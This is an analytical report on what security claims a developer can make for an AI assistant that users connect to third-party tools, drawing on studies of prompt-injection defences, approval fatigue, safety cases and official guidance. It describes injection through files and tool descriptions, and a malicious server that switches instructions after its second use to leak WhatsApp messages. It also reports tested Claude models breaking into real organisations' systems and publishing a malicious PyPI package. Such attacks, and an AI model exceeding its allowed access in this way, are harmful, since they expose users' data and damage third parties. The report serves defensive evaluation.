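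Separating data from instructions also fails when a user asks the agent to follow a document. Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs against the agent that Garby and colleagues built in their language. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A real bill and a false one from the same source have the same label, so a rule that blocked the false bill would also block the real one.

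These objections narrow the original guarantee. If the host checks every call correctly, the planner reads only trustworthy descriptions, and every unknown tool has the strictest labels, then an outsider's text can't add a consequential call that the user's request didn't provide for. The outsider may still influence what the agent writes, and the server that receives a permitted call may still misuse the data.

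### Asking the user

When a rule blocks a call, the host can ask the user to approve the call. User approval is a separate protection because it depends on the user's attention rather than on the code. Users who get frequent requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests.

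Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers' own files weren't at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most permission requests with a classifier. But even if people were three times as careful with their own files, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, which is much better but not a guarantee.

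This matters for flow rules too, because they often refer doubtful calls to the user. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their AgentDojo tests that a person would review and stop any consequential call caused by an injection. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this assumption is far too optimistic. A developer should therefore claim a guarantee only for calls that the host allows or blocks without asking the user.

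Asking users for approval less often may help. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the policies so it can try to avoid breaking them. With o3-mini as the model, they counted the approvals needed across all the AgentDojo tasks each agent completed. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average. Adding basic flow rules reduced this to 32.4, FIDES to 18.8 and Prudentia to about 17.

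Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten actions, the user answers one question instead of ten. This saves attention, but one careless answer permits all ten actions. People may read such questions more closely, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

### Users who want the harm

Flow rules do little against a malicious user because they treat the user's request as trustworthy. If a user asks the assistant to find a stranger's address and send threats, no outsider has tampered with the plan, so CaMeL would carry it out unless the model refused.

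Confidentiality rules can restrict users when somebody else sets the rules. A company could require that confidential files go only to permitted readers, even if an employee asks the agent to send them elsewhere. FIDES can enforce this if the company doesn't allow exceptions for requests from trusted users. However, this rule doesn't protect the stranger from threats.

Least privilege can help in the same way. A developer could limit every account to 20 outgoing messages a day, which would make mass harassment harder through any mail connector the host recognises. A user could get around the limit by writing a server that accepts one call and sends a thousand messages. To prevent this, the developer would have to forbid unreviewed servers or stop them from receiving data, and either would end open tool access.

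### The cost in usefulness

An agent that can't react freely to what it reads will fail at some ordinary tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models improve. These tests used no data-flow policies, so the whole loss came from the way CaMeL plans and runs tasks. When Garby and colleagues turned the policies on for the banking tasks, the completion rate fell by about half, to 18 of 48 runs. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences.

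Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons are unfair because they require the protected agent to finish without help, but count the unprotected agent's work as if a person had approved every consequential action. When no agent could ask for approval, the unprotected agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks with o3-mini, while FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. On this view, flow rules make an agent more independent, because they limit only risky flows and let the agent do everything else without asking.

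This argument works well for tasks whose steps don't depend on what outsiders have written. Prudentia blocked every attack in a test on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites without needing any approvals, but the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depended on data from tools in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but in 43.8% of its banking tasks. A developer therefore learns little from a single average about how much a protection would hinder its own users.

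The argument is weaker for unknown tools. If the host gives each of them the strictest labels, almost any use of their results in a consequential action counts as a risky flow. A user with two reviewed connectors might rarely see an approval request, but one who adds ten unreviewed connectors could see requests constantly and would probably soon approve them without reading them.

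## Which claims a developer can make before launch

By launch day, the developer of the example assistant will have attack results for some configurations, and perhaps some rules that the host enforces in every configuration. It then has to decide which tools its public claim should cover. In an open ecosystem, probably no developer can support the broadest claim, which promises a measured level of protection whatever tool a user connects.

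### The argument against covering every tool

1. A developer can claim a measured level of protection for a configuration only if it has tested that configuration or has a good reason to expect results from other configurations to carry over.
2. An open ecosystem contains configurations that the developer hasn't tested and for which it has no such reason.
3. Therefore, a developer can't claim a measured level of protection for every configuration in an open ecosystem.

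The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but people can challenge either one.

Requiring a test or a reason may seem to rule out too many claims. Browser makers describe how safe their browsers are without trying them on every web page, and carmakers do the same without crashing cars into every kind of wall. Read strictly, the requirement would prevent a developer from making a claim even about its own browser, because the browser will load new pages every day.

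A developer can make a claim about a case it hasn't tested if it has a good reason to expect the result. A carmaker can use physics to predict what happens when a car hits a wall it hasn't tried. A browser's developer can test the agent on pages kept out of training and expect similar results on similar pages. First-party and third-party tools therefore differ only in degree here, because a developer that reasons this way about new web pages can't reject equally good reasoning about a new mail connector. Testing a random sample of configurations can also support a claim, but only about how many of them fail.

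The premise about open ecosystems holds only if some tool combinations go untested and the developer has no good reason to expect test results to carry over to them. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that "the combinatorial space of tool interactions renders pre-deployment coverage inherently incomplete". They are describing agents that create and change their own tools, but outsiders who keep publishing tools cause the same difficulty. Incomplete coverage meets only the first condition, because the developer may still have good reason to expect the results to carry over.

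A defender of broad claims can argue that the best protections, such as refusals based on the user's intent and rules in the host, don't depend on the tool. If so, the developer has a reason to make claims about every configuration, including those that don't exist yet.

Neither the model's resistance to attacks nor the host's rules support a claim that every tool gets a measured level of protection. Resistance in one setting has been a poor guide to resistance in another, as Mythos 5's coding and browser results showed. A host rule can guarantee that certain calls won't happen with any tool, but it provides no success rate for the attacks it leaves open. An attacker can also write a server after launch specifically to defeat the assistant. Good results with honest tools give little reason to expect the same protection against that server, and one such configuration is enough to disprove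 a claim about all configurations.

The argument doesn't show that an agent with untested tools is unsafe. Developers can also still describe what they do. For example, they can write that they train the model to refuse harmful requests whatever tools it has. That statement can be true even if the training often fails, so readers shouldn't treat it as a measure of protection.

### Four claims for the example assistant

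A claim that covers every tool might read: "Whatever tools you connect, an outsider who controls one thing the assistant reads, and can rewrite that thing a hundred times, will get the assistant to send out private data in at most 2% of test scenarios." The developer can't build test scenarios for tools that nobody has written, so users can't tell what the 2% refers to.

A developer also can't assume that published research has tested whatever its own tests leave out. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that tested attacks and released code, prompts or other materials. Most of the 22 covered attacks on single agents through prompts, memory or tools. Threats that persist or develop over a long period received less attention. The 22 exclude studies without public materials, so more evidence may exist.

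A claim limited to first-party tools might read: "With only our browser and code runner connected, no skills installed and confirmations on, an outsider who controls one web page and can rewrite it a hundred times will get the assistant to send out private data in at most 2% of our test scenarios. We haven't measured protection with any other tool." The developer can check every part of this claim. Once the user connects another tool, the claim no longer applies to any part of the assistant, even the browser. In Li and Gao's trials, error messages from a third-party server led agents to misuse the host's own tools.

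A claim about a named list of connectors might read: "With any combination of the five connectors below, at the versions shown, the limit is 4% for an attacker who controls one web page, email or tracker comment. If a connector's version or tool definitions change, the assistant stops using it until we have tested it again." Five optional connectors form 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the developer can test them all. Ten form 1,024 and 20 form more than a million, so a developer with a long list has to test a sample and make a weaker claim.

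Developers will also find it hard to guarantee a fixed version of a remote server, because its operator can change the code without changing the definition. Brief testing may miss even a change in the definition. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes such a case. Researchers built a malicious server that showed a harmless instruction when the user installed it and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages, which it could read through a separate, trusted server. A tester who called the malicious server only once would have seen nothing wrong. The developer could reduce this risk by running its own fixed copies of the listed servers, where their authors allow it.

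If the host enforces limits on data access, a developer might make this claim about any tool: "You can connect any tool. In a session with a tool we haven't reviewed, the assistant can't open data from your other connectors or from earlier sessions, so the tool can't make the assistant send that data out. This doesn't protect what you type or anything stored in the tool itself." The claim holds whether the attack is in the tool's description or in its results, because the host withholds the data however the model behaves. Flow rules like those in CaMeL and FIDES would let the assistant do more, but they require trustworthy tool descriptions.

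To support this claim, the developer needs to review the host's code, have people try to get around the rule, and state what the claim assumes. One assumption is that an unreviewed server on the user's computer runs in a sandbox. Without a sandbox, the server could bypass the assistant and read the user's files directly.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What breaks it | What users learn |
|---|---|---|---|
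| Any tool | A reason for results to carry over to every tool, including hostile ones | One tool through which attacks succeed more often | A number that may not apply to their own tools |
| First-party tools only | Attacks through the developer's own tools, in the stated settings | Connecting anything else | How the assistant performs before they add to it |
| Named list at named versions | Attacks on combinations from the list | A hidden change to a listed server, or a tool from outside the list | Which of their tools the developer has tested, and when |
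| Any tool under enforced conditions | Code review, attempts to get around the rule, and stated assumptions | A bug, a false assumption or a route that avoids the host | Which harms the host prevents, and which tasks it won't allow |

There is some evidence that enforced conditions work better than scanning for attacks. Lin and colleagues ran 40 attacks three times each on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with GPT-5 as the model. Hermes can write new skills for itself based on its experience, and it doesn't scan them by default. All 40 attacks succeeded through this route and left a lasting skill behind. On the ordinary installation route, a scanner checks new skills, but it fully blocked only one of the 40 attacks.

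OpenClaw held all 40 requests for the user's approval, so none took effect. Lin and colleagues count this as blocking every attack, but they didn't test whether people would have approved the requests. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The session rule in the example claim avoids the risk of users approving an attack because it has no approval button.

### The case for a first-party limit

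A developer has good reasons to limit its claim to first-party tools. It controls their code and updates, so an outsider can't suddenly make the test results out of date by changing a server. It can also investigate failures fully, and it doesn't have to vouch for companies it knows little about. A narrow claim also gives the developer a reason to review more tools, since it can add each tool it tests properly to the claim.

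The main objection is that the claim leaves out much of what people use the product for. Users connect mailboxes and trackers because the assistant can do little for them otherwise, and companies promote their connector directories as part of the product. A buyer who reads "at most 2%" on a page that also advertises hundreds of connectors could easily assume that the figure covers them, so the claim could mislead even though it is true.

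The limit also shifts responsibility to people who are poorly equipped to take it. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that engineers used to read the specifications and review the security of two systems before connecting them. With MCP, a product manager can link a data warehouse, a mailbox and a customer-support system without an engineer. Errico and colleagues work for companies that sell security and compliance products, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but their description of how people connect tools is accurate. A statement that other tools are "not covered" doesn't help that manager decide which of the three to leave out.

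The boundary can also be wrong without the developer knowing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies' computers. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

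In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Neither company had noticed the open connection. Anthropic found the incidents in July 2026 only because it searched old test records after OpenAI reported a similar problem. It later found a fourth incident, from January.

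In these tests, models were asked to carry out attacks and ran without the released product's safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often connectors leak data. They do show that a developer can be wrong even about whether its test is connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape it under close supervision.

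The developer of the example assistant should check its boundary just as directly. The developer could have the code runner try to contact an outside address. It could also try to load an unlisted tool by every route the product offers, such as a skill, a shared workspace or a saved setting. If any attempt succeeds, the tests behind the first-party claim may have covered a different configuration from the one the developer described.

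Despite these objections, a first-party claim is a good starting point because it gives users one number they can interpret. A developer that promotes connectors should also publish a list of popular ones it has tested and the rule it enforces for the rest, since different claims can apply to different sessions of the same product.

### The comparison with automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles already limit their safety claims to stated conditions. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, calls these conditions the *operational design domain*. They can include the kind of road, the area, the weather, the time of day and the speed. For example, a maker might design a system to drive only on mapped motorways, in dry weather and below 60 km/h. The maker then only has to show that the system is safe under those conditions.

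The assistant's domain would be a set of tools, versions, permissions and safeguards. Defining a claim this way is useful because the developer has to plan for what happens when the assistant is used outside that domain. When a vehicle is about to leave its domain, the system asks the driver to take over or brings the vehicle to a safe stop, depending on the level of automation. An agent usually keeps running when a user connects an untested tool. A host that enforced its domain could withhold private data from that session, or at least tell the user that the published figures no longer apply.

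The comparison with vehicles fails in three ways. A vehicle can detect rain or check its position on a map, but a host can't detect when a remote server's operator changes the code. Attackers also look for the conditions in which an agent performs worst, while rain falls regardless of how well a car handles it. A new road changes a car's surroundings but not its abilities, whereas a payment connector changes what the agent reads and also lets it spend money.

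An agent is easier to stop than a car in one respect, because a host can refuse a tool call instantly, while a car at speed needs somewhere to pull over. But an agent that stops after cancelling one booking and before making another can leave the user worse off than if it had never started. The developer therefore needs to test what happens when the host blocks a call partway through a task.

### Safety cases

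A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given operating environment. Its author breaks one broad claim into smaller ones that people can test or dispute. *Safety case template for frontier AI* distinguishes three kinds of argument in its 2024 proposal:

- Inability: the system can't cause the harm.
- Control: it can't cause the harm given the safeguards around it.
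- Trustworthiness: it could cause the harm but will consistently behave well.

An inability argument is the easiest to invalidate in an open ecosystem, because a user can connect a tool that supplies the missing ability. The session rule for unreviewed tools is a control argument. A claim that the model will refuse to threaten strangers through any mail connector depends on the model's trustworthiness.

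Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case for a hypothetical assistant. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute. The case concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer supports it as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such people would need.
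2. A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil the requests, and the developer records how long this takes.
3. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add.
4. A model of attackers' behaviour combines these times with estimates of how long people would be willing to keep trying, and compares the risk with and without the assistant.
5. The red team continues after launch. The developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk passes a set limit.

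A new tool can undermine such a case even if every safeguard stays as strong as before. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours without the assistant and 40 hours with an unprotected version of it, and getting around the safeguards takes another 80. Using the assistant then takes 120 hours, so the attacker is better off without it. If a new connector cuts the 40 hours to 10, the total drops to 90 and the assistant saves the attacker time. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison when users gain powerful tools, even if the red team's results haven't changed.

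The case also depends on premises that users can make false by connecting third-party tools. One is that the test requests represent those in real use, and another is that the model behaves in real use as it did in the test. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the developer can correct a growing risk within a month, a period they chose only as an example. At its average growth rate, the catalogue of public tools that Stein counted would grow by roughly 32% while the developer took that month to respond.

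The UK institute's general guidance on misuse safeguards has five steps. In AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, it recommends that developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which people and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, with outsiders either producing or checking some of it.
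4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification.

For an agent, the assumptions in step 1 should include the permitted tools. If a developer writes "users can't use the assistant to harass people" without specifying the tools, the claim covers any tool, perhaps unintentionally.

A safety case gives outside reviewers specific premises to check. The AI Security Institute suggests showing the justification to relevant third parties and publishing a version with sensitive details removed. However, a safety case can't supply missing evidence, and a long one can make a weak premise harder to notice.

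### What official and industry guidance asks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to evaluate these models with supporting software and tools that match the models' expected use. They agree to update their reports to the AI Office if a change, such as access to additional tools, undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

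Testing only first-party tools would fit badly with this, since a developer that runs a connector directory clearly expects people to use connectors. But the Code doesn't set out which combinations to test, and it binds only model developers, so companies that only write connectors can't sign it.

The NSA's guidance is aimed at organisations that adopt MCP and programmers who build its clients and servers. It warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new abilities or access to more data without fresh approval. The NSA recommends that organisations:

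- keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with its version, patch history and known weaknesses;
- prefer maintained projects, and review their code where possible;
- filter outgoing connections and run tools in sandboxes;
- treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if somebody has vetted the tool;
- log each call with its exact inputs and the identities involved.

This is sound advice for a company with a security team, but a person who adds a connector at home can't do most of it. The NSA also concludes that MCP's security depends more on how carefully people implement it than on what the protocol guarantees. A developer therefore can't support a safety claim just by saying its assistant follows MCP.

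The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work of securing agents among developers, deployers, users and outside services. The Forum expects developers to anticipate how people will deploy their models, assess the general risks and keep improving defences against prompt injection. Deployers, the companies that offer an agent to users, can restrict its permissions, sandbox it and watch for unusual behaviour. Users decide what the agent may access. Outside services that agents visit, such as shops, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

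The brief lists tool makers as a separate group but gives them no specific duties. This is surprising because a tool's maker is often the only party that knows when its code has changed. A directory could require tool makers to announce changes in advance, keep old versions available for testing and report security problems. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that some developers use directories of vetted tools while letting users add others, and that an outside tool can be tested in a sandbox before it gets real data. It doesn't specify who should run that test.

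The Forum's brief and the UK institute's principles also cover different threats. The brief covers attacks on honest users' agents and accidental harm to those users, and treats cyberattacks by malicious users as a separate subject. The institute's principles cover misuse. A developer that followed only one of the two documents could lack support for the part of its launch claim that the other covers.

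None of these documents makes anyone responsible for testing the combination of tools that a user connects. The company that runs the host is in the best position to do it, because its software can detect every connected tool and refuse a combination. A tool maker knows only its own tool, and the user knows the whole set but usually can't test it. The company can't test every combination, but it can choose what the host does when a user creates an untested one.

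### When a claim stops applying

A claim becomes void when its evidence is no longer about the product in use. If the evidence is still about that product but may be out of date, the developer needs to run new tests. The developer should publish, with the claim, a list of which events would void it and which would require new tests, because the developer will be tempted to interpret them in its own favor once a new model is ready to ship.

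| Event | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| A user connects a tool or skill outside the stated set | Void for every session in which it is available |
| A listed tool's version, description, inputs or permissions change | Void for configurations with that tool until the developer retests them |
| A listed server gets a new owner or operator | The same, even if the definitions stay the same |
| The developer changes the model or weakens a safeguard | Void until the developer repeats the main tests |
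| The host starts approving actions that it used to ask about | Void where the claim assumed confirmations |
| Somebody publishes a better attack on a similar agent | New tests with that attack, within a stated number of days |
| A failure or near miss occurs in real use | Suspended for similar configurations until the developer finds the cause |
| The claim's end date passes | Void until renewed |

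Switching models during a conversation counts as changing the model. For instance, if a flagged conversation continues with Opus 4.8, a claim based only on tests of Opus 5 wouldn't cover the rest of the conversation.

Developments outside the company can matter just as much. The UK's AI Security Institute noted in 2024 that users may get new capabilities from a model when somebody releases a new agent framework or finds a way around the model's safeguards. A developer that retests only after its own updates will miss these events.

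After a failure, the developer also has to look for earlier causes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the stage at which a failure becomes visible from the stage at which someone created the conditions for it. Suppose the assistant posts a customer's address in a public tracker. The model made the visible mistake, but the cause may be that someone gave the connector access to every project when it needed only one. Retraining the model might improve its score on the same test without removing the excessive permission.

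Each claim needs an end date because the developer can't detect every change. Three months may be too long for a claim about a list of remote connectors. A claim about first-party tools can reasonably last longer, provided the developer keeps trying new attacks.

### What monitoring after launch can add

After launch, the developer can count how often people connect each tool. With these counts, it can draw a random sample of real configurations, test the most common ones first and notice when a new connector becomes popular. It could then replace a forecast in its original claim with a measurement.

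Monitoring can also reveal attacks that nobody thought to test and misuse that becomes clear only over many calls, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. But a period without known incidents is weaker evidence of safety if the monitor misses some failures. If a monitor detects a fraction *d* of failures and finds none in *n* independent sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(*nd*), instead of 3/*n*. For 30,000 sessions, the limit is about 0.01% with a perfect monitor and 0.1% with one that catches a tenth of failures.

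Even that limit applies only to the failure rate in ordinary use. If attackers targeted 300 of the 30,000 sessions, only those 300 are evidence of how well the agent resists attacks. With the same monitor, as many as 10% of the attacks could have succeeded. The developer usually doesn't know how many attacks there were, so it can't calculate resistance from incident reports and has to keep running its own attacks on the agent.

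Monitoring at the host also can't show what a server does with the data it receives. To help detect misuse, the developer could connect popular tools to test mailboxes, put a fake password in one message and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. If only one mail connector had handled the password, an alarm would be strong evidence against that connector or whoever runs it. The absence of an alarm would mean little, since a thief might ignore the password or use it months later.

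To investigate an incident, the developer needs records of which tools were connected, their versions, and what data passed between them. These records contain users' mail and files, so the developer has another store of private data to protect. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an open research problem. For many purposes, the developer can keep only tool names, versions and fingerprints of results. Those records would be enough to find everyone who used a bad version, but often not enough to work out what data it took from them.

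The developer also has to search the right records. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed another set of runs that also had access, which included the January incident. Anthropic found that set only while gathering records for an outside reviewer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious. A developer that looks for connector leaks only in sessions with unreviewed tools could make the same mistake, so it should also search some sessions in which it believes a leak is impossible.
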